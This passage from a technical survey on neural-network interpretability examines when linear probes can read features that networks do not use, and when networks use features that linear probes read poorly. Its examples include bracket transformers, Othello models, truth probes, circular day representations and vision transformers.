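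| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature vectors themselves | The recovered vectors match known ones, apart from order, sign and length |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the original activations | The network behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Erasing, patching or steering it changes behaviour, and further tests confirm the pathway |
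| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An explanation in terms of features describes the computation | It correctly predicts the results of interventions that researchers didn't use to build it |

Shi and colleagues stress that a higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. For example, a network may use a feature that no linear probe reads accurately, which would support level 5 without level 2 for linear readouts. Level 3 is hard to test in a trained language model because nobody knows the true feature vectors. The illusory patch in the tiny network changes the output exactly as intended but fails level 5, because the signal normally travels through h₃. It would also fail level 6, because someone who believed the network reads x through (1, 1, 0) would wrongly predict that setting h₃ to zero leaves the output unchanged.

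## Features that can be read but are not used

It is tempting to conclude from a probe's success that the network uses the feature, because networks also read their activations with weighted sums. The argument goes like this:

1. A linear probe reads the feature by taking one weighted sum of the activations.
2. The next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations.
3. The next layer can therefore read the feature.
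4. Training makes useful features easy to read.
5. The network therefore uses the feature.

### Where the argument fails

A probe fitted to one activation vector takes a single weighted sum, but some probes combine information that no neuron receives. For example, the syntax probes discussed below join the vectors of up to three tokens, while an MLP neuron's input is only one token's vector.

The claim about the next layer is nearly true. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) note in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that an attention head copies information between tokens with a linear map, and that the output matrix is also linear. But which tokens a head copies from depends on the product of linear functions of two tokens' vectors, and most layers normalise the vector before reading it. Neither of these steps is linear.

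These two claims imply only that some set of weights would let the next layer read the feature. With the weights the layer learned in training, the feature may have almost no effect. In a large model, though, the next layer reads almost every direction at least slightly. Pythia-6.9B has about 16,000 MLP neurons in each layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a change in almost any direction alters the input to some neurons. A feature therefore usually goes unused because its effects are too small to change the output or because they die out in later layers.

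Even if training makes useful features readable, it does not follow that readable features are useful. Suppose a probe can read 900 of a model's 1,000 useful features, along with 2% (2,000) of 100,000 useless combinations of features. Only 900 of the 2,900 readable features, or 31%, are then useful. The readable XORs described earlier suggest that readable but useless combinations are not rare.

### What training makes readable

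*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the best support for the claim about training. It considers a layer with too few dimensions to keep every interaction on a fixed list, where an interaction is a combination of input properties such as "French and a question". Training with cross-entropy loss to predict the next token then favours the directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction.

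In the simplest case, where the directions are at right angles, a direction's priority is its frequency times its usefulness. For example, an interaction in 10% of texts with a usefulness of 1 would rank above one in 1% of texts with a usefulness of 5. When directions overlap, the theory picks out a subspace, after a whitening step that puts the directions on a common scale, and no longer ranks individual named features.

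The paper tested these predictions in synthetic settings, in transformers trained for the purpose, and in pretrained language models. In all three, the predicted directions became the most linearly readable. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective for steering.

This result supports the argument better than the claim that useful features are readable, because it describes competition that tends to keep useless features from being readable. If competition cut the share of useless combinations that are readable in the earlier example from 2% to 0.1%, 900 of the 1,000 readable features would be useful.

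The theory predicts which features become the most readable, but a probe can often detect features ranked much lower, because a tiny signal is enough if the noise is even smaller. A direction can also rank high because it is very common, even if it has little usefulness. Usefulness here means how much a feature helps predict text in general, whereas a researcher usually wants to know whether the model uses a feature at one layer to produce one kind of answer.

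Other work on the origins of linear structure also leaves open whether the network uses it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear structure to next-token prediction together with a bias in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how often facts occur in the training data. As Lee and colleagues summarise this line of work, a relation such as "plays the trumpet" tends to become linear only when its subjects and objects often appear together. A relation can therefore be readable because it is common in the training data.

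Saurez and colleagues prove that if a network decodes a feature through a linear map, the information must lie in the same subspace in every context. This shows that use implies readability, but inferring use from readability would require the converse. They also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the model was about 95% accurate while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too. This is some evidence that reading features linearly pushes a network to store them in a linear format, but it doesn't show that the network reads everything stored that way.

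### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies a task whose relevant features have exact definitions. The inputs are strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and the model predicts the next bracket. To close a bracket correctly, it must find the most recent one that is still open. Depth is the number of brackets open after each bracket in the string, which for ([{}]) is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the nesting.

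The models had two layers, one attention head per layer and at most 64 dimensions. They were at least 98% accurate at closing brackets opened ten or more positions earlier. The second-layer head put about 98% of its attention on the matching open bracket.

The researchers removed the directions their probes used and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. Separately, they masked the attention link between a closing position and its matching bracket.

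| Intervention | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop with a random control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Remove 32 distance directions | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| Mask the link to the matching bracket | 96.7 | 1.4 |

Removing the depth directions did not reduce performance on four harder versions of the task, where the depth probe's R-squared was between 0.71 and 0.89. Depth is a more convincing example of a readable feature than distance, whose probe had an R-squared of −0.17, worse than always guessing the average.

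However, the researchers removed these directions after the last layer, when only the output matrix remained and the attention head had already found the matching bracket. When they removed the same directions from the vectors that determine where the second layer's head attends, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Some of this drop may be general damage, since removing even a few random directions harms such a small model. But it suggests that the network uses the directions before the last layer and not afterwards.

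A similar experiment with English sentences gave much the same result. A model of the same size had to match a verb to its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. Masking the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth run, the first layer did part of the matching, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers masked the link in both layers.

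### When removing a direction leaves the feature in place

A probe on the bracket models' final activations identified the innermost open bracket perfectly, yet removing the probe's direction did far less harm than masking the attention link. The output matrix takes only these activations as input, so it must get the bracket's type from them. The small effect therefore suggests the removal was incomplete.

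*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how common this problem can be. Suppose a layer stores a feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number. Performance collapses if the next layer reads the first number, even though y is still there, but doesn't change if it reads the second, even though the network depends on y. Neither result shows whether the network needs y.

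Jiang trained small models on three tasks. Two of these were to output the parity of a string of zeros and ones (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) and to combine a sequence of permutations. On these two tasks, removing the probe's direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. But new probes could still read the answer as well as before. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

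Jiang then removed up to 100 directions with iterative nullspace projection. This eliminated 78 to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. The probed feature was the answer the models had to output, so we know in advance that they needed it, and the small effect of removing one direction was therefore a false negative.

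In one of the four training runs for the remaining combination, removing 23 directions reduced new probes to chance accuracy, but the model performed the task as well as before. Some information about the answer must therefore have remained in a form that these probes couldn't detect.

On the third task, the models had to output the depth of a bracket sequence. Removing 32 depth directions reduced a transformer's above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for removing random directions. Depth is readable in both studies, but Jiang's models had to output it, while Sharma and colleagues measured only whether their models closed brackets correctly.

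A network may also make little use of a feature in the layer where a probe reads it best. In a pretrained Mamba model (which updates a running state instead of using attention) that Jiang fine-tuned to output depth, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in layer 23. Removing the probe's direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while doing the same in layer 19 lowered it by 46. The size of the larger drop is uncertain because it varied by about 20 points between training runs. In two Pythia models, probe accuracy also peaked in a later layer than the effect of removal.

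### Truth features in Gemma-2-9B

A network may depend on one part of a probe's direction and very little on another. Tiwari and colleagues examined this with a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model was prompted to answer incorrectly. Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's True or False answers, so the answers depend on something in that direction.

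The researchers then divided the probe's highest-ranked SAE features into shared features, which also ranked high by the gradient of the model's answer, and probe-only features, which did not. Ablating 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large sets of probe-only features changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed about 1%. The probe's own score, however, shifted about five times as much when the researchers ablated probe-only features as when they ablated shared ones.

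The gap between 27% and 6% overstates the difference between the groups. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which guaranteed them some advantage. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Random features still changed only 1%, so the model seems to use the probe-only features a little.

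The changed answers also make it unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features switched 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. This could happen if the features carried a truth signal, but also if they only made the model more likely to answer "True".

### Answers that a probe reads but the model does not give

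A model may also give wrong answers while a probe reads the right ones from its activations. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines it as the case where some function of the model's internal activity ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outward behaviour. Across three language models, the internal method beat every external one tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. For example, the gap would be 40% if the best external method ranked 60% of answer pairs correctly and the internal one ranked 84% correctly.

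No experiment can test every external function, so a better way of querying the model might close part of the gap. A study of syntax shows that the method of querying can matter a lot.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second. Choosing the noun closest to "to leave" gives the right answer with "told" but the wrong one with "promised".

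One study compared three measurements on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German: the model's own answers, the best score from applying its output matrix to any layer, and the best score from a linear probe. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the model's answers and the output matrix both scored 0.792, while the probe scored 1.000. The gap was widest on "promised" sentences when the model had to choose between two paraphrases, where it scored 0.583.

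The perfect probe score is the highest across 40 layers and five combinations of tokens, and each sentence changes the score by about two percentage points. A probe could also have memorised which verbs go with which answer. Lu and colleagues tested the 14B model's probe only on verbs missing from its training data. Using their usual tokens, it still scored about 0.94 on "promised" sentences, so memorisation can't explain most of its success. In the six smaller models, the probes depended heavily on recognising the verb.

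The order of the options explained most of the 14B model's gap. In two versions of the test that averaged over both orders, its accuracy rose to 0.917 and 0.938. The model could evidently use most of what the probe read, although its accuracy on the original prompts didn't show this. The smallest instruction-tuned model's accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 even with the order balanced.

In that smallest model, adding the probe's direction to the activations corrected none of its wrong answers at any strength. Copying whole activation vectors from another sentence did help, and worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. There, vectors from sentences the model had answered correctly corrected 37 percentage points more of its errors than vectors from sentences it had answered wrongly. In the 14B model, copying also worked best ten layers after the probe's best layer,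 but in two models without instruction tuning the two best layers were nearly the same.

Instruction tuning may therefore delay the point at which the answer takes a form that the output can use. The evidence is tentative, because there were few sentences and the effect varied erratically between layers. In the smallest model, the effect was slightly negative at layer 20.

### Causal direction

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a larger gap on questions about cause and effect. Their 80 test questions came with invented evidence that contradicted common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a probe on questions whose evidence agreed with common sense, then used it unchanged on the 80 test questions. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate on every model in the main comparison, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes-or-no answers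 were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

Several interventions tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses what the probe reads:

- Projecting out the main directions in which paired questions differed removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions. Random directions had almost no effect.
- Moving the activations along this direction by itself barely changed the model's accuracy.
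- Copying the whole activation vector at layer 27 from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

The erasure result doesn't show that the model uses causal direction. The erased directions came from comparing the paired questions, so they include anything else that differs between the questions. LEACE, which removes only what linear probes can read about the label, reduced the difference in outputs by 21.6%. This suggests that most of the 96.3% reduction came from erasing something other than causal direction.

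The copied vector is also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so by layer 27 the causal reasoning may be finished and the vector may already contain the other question's answer.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main test partly coincided with the format of the question, so the probe may have been partly reading the format. In a more carefully controlled test with six kinds of question, the probe and a 14B model's answers were both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared.

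Changing the answer format also removed most of the gap on the original kind of question. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when it had to answer yes or no, but 0.988 when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A". Calling the information unused is therefore misleading, because the model seems to use it for one type of question and not for another.

### Concept hierarchies

Directions that read a feature equally well can differ greatly in how well they steer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". They used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from its representation of "Tokyo" at one layer to its representation of "Japan" at a later one. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent concept, such as "part of Japan".

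To measure readability, they checked how often the largest inner product picked out the correct parent. To measure steering, they subtracted one parent's direction at every layer, added another's, and checked whether the new parent became the more probable answer. These are the success rates for the models with the highest and lowest steering scores:

| Type of concept | Llama 3.2 3B, reading | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, steering |
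|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

An organism's parent in the hierarchy could be read from Qwen3 14B nearly as well as from Llama, but steering worked less than a fifth as often in Qwen. The researchers had already excluded every relation that the models got wrong in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen must have some way of getting from an organism to its parent. The low steering score is therefore better evidence that Qwen uses other directions than that it doesn't use the hierarchy.

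Sakata and colleagues also fitted their map on one type of concept and tested it on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings often stayed fairly accurate, but steering success dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. A direction that works for reading several domains may reflect something they share, while the model's predictions depend on directions specific to each domain.

### Why a readable feature may have no effect

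There are at least four reasons why a feature might be readable at some point in a network without affecting the output from there.

An unused feature may be readable because it is a by-product of another computation. A nonlinear layer that processes "French" and "question" together can leave a trace of their XOR, even if no later layer uses it.

A network may not use a feature because the information is in the wrong place. The feature can't affect the answer if it appears after the last layer that would use it, or if it is stored at a token that no attention head copies from. The depth directions at the end of the bracket models are probably unused for this reason.

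A feature's signal may be strong enough for a probe to detect but too weak to affect the next layer. Suppose a neuron in that layer outputs ReLU(r − 0.5), where r is the weighted sum of its inputs, and French text raises r from 0 to 0.3. A probe that checks whether r is above 0.15 can detect French perfectly if there is little noise, but the neuron outputs 0 whether or not the text is French. If the signal were twice as strong, the neuron would output 0.1 for French text.

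Removing a readable feature may leave the output unchanged because another pathway carries the same information. In Jiang's example, where h = (y, y), suppose y is either 0 or 1, and compare a network that outputs the second number with one that outputs the larger of the two. Removing the first number changes neither output, because the first network doesn't use it and the other can rely on the second number. Removing the second number instead distinguishes the networks, because the output then stops depending on y in the network that uses only that number, but not in the one that takes the larger.

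Different experiments point to each of these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Erase the feature at every layer and token, and check with new probes that it has gone | Behaviour stays the same everywhere |
| Wrong place or layer | Repeat the erasure or patching at other layers and tokens | It has an effect elsewhere |
| Signal too weak | Gradually increase the signal along the feature vector | Nothing changes until the signal passes a certain size |
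| Another pathway | Erase both copies together, or erase one while holding later components at their original activations | An effect appears that erasing one copy alone didn't produce |

As with other interventions, the erasures need random controls, and an amplified signal should stay within the range that real inputs produce.

None of the studies above establishes that a feature is a by-product. That explanation is the broadest because it requires that intervening on the feature has no effect anywhere in the network, and most experiments intervene at only one or a few layers.

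### Inputs nobody has tested

Even a null result at every layer and token covers only the inputs and outputs that the researchers measured. The feature could still matter for other inputs or outputs, and the bracket models may be an example.

A bracket string can end only when no bracket is open, and at the maximum depth the next bracket must be a closing one. Knowing the depth would therefore help a model predict the next symbol in these cases. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the depth directions after the last layer didn't reduce accuracy, but they measured accuracy only on closing brackets, where the model needs to know which bracket to close. The output may still depend on depth when a string is about to end or reaches its maximum depth.

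A larger test set helps only with inputs of the same kind. If removing a feature changes none of n randomly chosen answers, we can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 3/n of such answers. (If the true share were p, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is about 3/n.) For 1,000 answers, that is 0.3%, so if the model answers a million similar questions a day, removing the feature could still change up to about 3,000 of those answers. The bound doesn't apply to questions that differ in kind from the test questions, as Ding and Zhang's two answer formats differ from each other.

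Nobody can test every input, so a feature that seems unused could always matter on an untested one, but that possibility is not evidence that the feature is used. Researchers can search for the inputs where use is most likely. For each text in a large collection, they can multiply the feature's value by the gradient of the output along its feature vector, which estimates how much the output would change without the feature. Erasing the feature on the highest-scoring texts is a much harder test of the claim that it is unused than erasing it on random texts. The search can still miss cases where the feature matters only in combination with another, or where the gradient is zero until the signal passes a threshold.

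## Features that are used but hard to read with a linear probe

A linear probe can also miss a feature that a network depends on. If a network's answers reliably follow a feature, the activations at every layer must contain information about it, so a probe that fails at every layer has missed that information.

Saurez and colleagues prove that a feature the network uses must be readable, but only if the network decodes it through a linear map. A network may instead use a related feature, combine several tokens, or decode a feature over several nonlinear steps, so the proof doesn't rule out features that are used but hard to read with a linear probe.

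### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as D3 and E3, and the network learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was just 0.02% for a network trained without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, so the network had to keep track of the board in some form.

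Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. These are the ranges across the eight layers:

| Probe | Error on the trained network (%) | Error on an untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1 | 26.7–28.9 |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 1.7–11.3 | 25.4–26.4 |

They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's "yours". With these labels, the error of linear probes ranged from 9.1% in the earliest layer to 0.4% in the best one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures.

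The first set of linear probes failed because a disc's colour is an XOR of two other features. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Suppose the network adds a vector a for "mine" and −a for "yours". For a black disc, it then adds a on black's turns and −a on white's turns, so the average is close to zero. The same is true for white discs. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. If it recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, its error would be about 23.5%, close to what Li and colleagues found.

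Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the new directions. For each of 1,000 positions, they chose one square to change and added the probe's direction for its new state at every layer. They then counted the network's errors, which were the moves it predicted that were illegal on the altered board and the legal ones it missed. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, the figures were 0.02 and 2.73.

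In the second half of the game, the network often had the right moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network may use both this representation and some shortcut.

Three possible states for each of 64 squares give 192 probe directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. It computes a matrix B from the activation vector with a linear map, and scores each combination as

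rᵀ B f

For any one square and state, the new probe's output is still a weighted sum of the activations, so an ordinary linear probe could read the same information. The new probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same number of parameters reduced their accuracy to 85%. This comparison favours the new probe because it was trained under its constraint, while the separate probes were compressed only after training.

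The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes. This result shows that separate probes can read every square correctly without revealing how the squares are related. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself builds the board from squares and states.

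### Days and months on a circle

A single linear readout can also fail to capture a feature that has more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around one circle and the months around another.

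Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A readout along Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 detects Wednesday perfectly, although the R-squared is only 1/3. If a researcher instead probes for the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the R-squared is at most 0.66, because Sunday lies next to Monday on the circle. No linear probe on these two coordinates can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, since a straight line can only cut a circle into two unbroken arcs. In a real model, probes may do better than this by using information outside the circle.

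Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The intervention had three steps:

1. Reduce the activation vectors for the day or month to their five main directions of variation, and fit a linear map from these to points on a circle.
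2. Replace the original day's point with the point for another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts, which removes other information about the original day.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

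The fit alone is weak evidence of a circle, because a linear map from five dimensions can place seven points almost anywhere. The plane that the autoencoder found without day labels is better evidence. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening in that plane made the model favour the new answer by 2.01 logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens), compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. At layer 6, intervening in the plane from layer 8 still produced a preference of 2.32 logits, but the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

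An earlier title of the paper by Engels and colleagues called these circular features not linear, which started a dispute. Chris Olah responded that the linear representation hypothesis is mainly about features being directions, and that it matters less whether each feature has only one dimension (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). Engels and colleagues now agree that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane.

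It is still debatable whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues count a representation as one feature if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle passes this test, since a horizontal coordinate of 1 on the unit circle means the vertical coordinate must be 0. But separate features can also be correlated, as French and formality might be, so the test can't show whether the network treats the two coordinates as one feature.

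Their interventions are more relevant evidence. When they moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle, which takes both coordinates to compute, so it seems reasonable to call the circle one feature for this task. Either way, a researcher needs two readouts to recover it, and erasing only one coordinate would leave much of the information about the day.

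### Features coded by size

Two readouts per feature wouldn't be enough for the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. These were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read tokens one at a time and store all information from earlier tokens in a single vector. They had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A network with 64 dimensions repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so its vector after the last symbol must have contained nearly all the symbols.

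Large networks stored each position in its own set of directions. Small ones used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and marked its position by the length of the vector. For example, "cat, dog, cat" might become

h = 1 × cat + 0.1 × dog + 0.01 × cat = 1.01 × cat + 0.1 × dog

The network outputs the symbol with the largest coefficient, receives that symbol as its next input, subtracts it, and repeats with what is left. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

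Reading the second symbol from this vector is like reading the second digit of a number. If symbols are chosen independently, the first position contributes 100 times as much variance as the second. The best linear readout of whether "dog" is second therefore has an R-squared of about 1%.

Csordás and colleagues tried to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence without changing the rest. The table shows how often three interventions produced the intended sequence, for networks with different numbers of dimensions:

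| Intervention | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the directions for a single position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Replace the directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Add the difference between two symbols, scaled for the position | 87% | 91% | 94% |

The third intervention also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network encodes position by size. The evidence that the small networks do so is that the third intervention works on them and the other two fail. When the researchers fixed the scaling parameters instead of learning them, accuracy on the 64-dimensional network fell to 21%.

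A linear probe couldn't recover the sequence from that network, and neither could a nonlinear one that predicted all the symbols at once. A probe that removed the symbols one by one was 98% accurate. Csordás and colleagues found this code only in small networks trained on a task that needs the symbols in order, and they didn't test whether transformers learn anything similar.

### Reading the wrong token

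Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid with 100% accuracy. The network has 12 layers and represents each patch of the image as a token. It computes its final answer from an extra token, called the CLS token.

They fitted linear probes for the total count to individual tokens. They also used activation patching, copying single tokens' vectors between images with different counts:

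| Layers | Object token: probe | Object token: copying | CLS token: probe | CLS token: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Can add or remove an object | Low accuracy | No effect |
| Middle, roughly 6 to 9 | Rising, but below 90% | Moves the answer towards the other image's count | Rises above 90% | No effect |
| Final | Above 90% | No effect | Above 90% | Changes the answer to the other image's count |

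The middle layers provide the clearest case of a feature that the network uses but a linear probe reads poorly. When one image contained a square and another contained the same square and a rectangle, copying the square's token from the second image into the first changed the answer from 1 to 2. The first image already contained the square, so the copied token must have carried information about the rest of the second image.

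That information seems to have been incomplete. Copying the rectangle's token at layers 7 and 8 from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Each token may hold a rough or partial count that the network combines across tokens. The probe received only one object token per image, so a probe on several object tokens together might have read the count well.

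The probes may also have had too few training examples. Huang and Chang describe a dataset with 750 training images, fewer than the 768 entries in each token's vector. They checked the patching results on 20 pairs of images, using one trained network.

High accuracy can be just as unhelpful for finding where a network uses a feature. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, to tell prompts about following directions from prompts about logical expressions. Its accuracy was 1.000 at all 32 layers because the direction prompts contain words like "left" and the logic prompts contain words like "True".

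The effects of interventions did differ between layers. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the average text and image embeddings and removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on following directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Accuracy on following directions fell by about 21 points when they removed it at layer 6 or 7, and by at most 6 points when they removed it at any layer before layer 5. Removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect.

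Zhang and colleagues also report a direction that affects Qwen3-VL-8B's answers but distinguishes prompts poorly. At layer 8, its accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt was only 0.540, compared with an average of 0.825 for random directions. This is weak evidence that the model uses a feature that is hard to read, because removing the direction mainly harmed answers about coloured objects and hardly affected the model's ability to follow directions. The probe may have tested the wrong feature.

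### Features with a small share of the variance

A linear probe may perfectly read a feature that other methods miss. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had two outputs. The easy one copied a single input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the final layer read both linearly.

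Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. If each feature's two values are equally common, the gap between the class averages was therefore about three times as large for the easy feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clear groups for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

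Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers for either feature, without affecting the other, by adding or subtracting that feature's difference of means. The difference in variance therefore didn't mean that the hard feature mattered less. Reversing the answers for the hard feature took a smaller change because its two classes were closer together.

Part of the bias arises because networks learn the easy feature first, and training on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated feature from different intermediate results, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

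The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In one image task, shape accounted for more variance than colour in the representations of residual networks (ResNets), although the networks learned colour more easily. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to how difficult or important a feature is.

This matters most when researchers don't know which features to look for. Methods that keep the directions with the most variance tend to drop features like the hard one. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar problem, because they are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and representing a low-variance feature reduces it less. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. Ignoring variance doesn't solve it either, because most directions in that layer don't affect the two outputs.

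### Whether stronger probes are the cure

A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, as happened with the Othello network. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong on about 26% of squares, so they couldn't work out the board just from the move information in its activations. Their success on the trained network therefore depended on something the network had learned.

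The nonlinear probes were misleading about which features the network stores. If the network stores whether each disc is "mine" or "yours", and also whose turn it is, a nonlinear probe can combine the two to get the disc's colour, even if the network doesn't store colour itself. Comparison with an untrained network can't detect this problem, because the untrained network lacks the features that the probe would combine.

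A probe doesn't need much capacity to do this. In the earlier example where a layer stores "French" and "question" as two numbers, a probe with two hidden neurons can compute their XOR as

ReLU(French − question) + ReLU(question − French)

A nonlinear probe can compute the XOR of two features itself, so it could be perfectly accurate even if the network never computed the XOR. A larger probe can compute more complicated features, so its success is weaker evidence that the network had already computed them.

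Intervening through a probe doesn't necessarily show which label matches the network's own format. Li and colleagues changed the Othello network's activations step by step until their nonlinear probe predicted a different colour for a disc. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, this left 0.12 errors per position, almost the same as the 0.10 from adding a "mine" or "yours" direction. Both methods therefore show that the network uses information about the disc. But Li and colleagues' intervention probably changed whether the network represented the disc as "mine" or "yours", which then changed the probe's prediction of its colour.

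The linear result is more specific, because one direction per square and state works on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits a board encoded as "mine" and "yours" better than one encoded as black and white.

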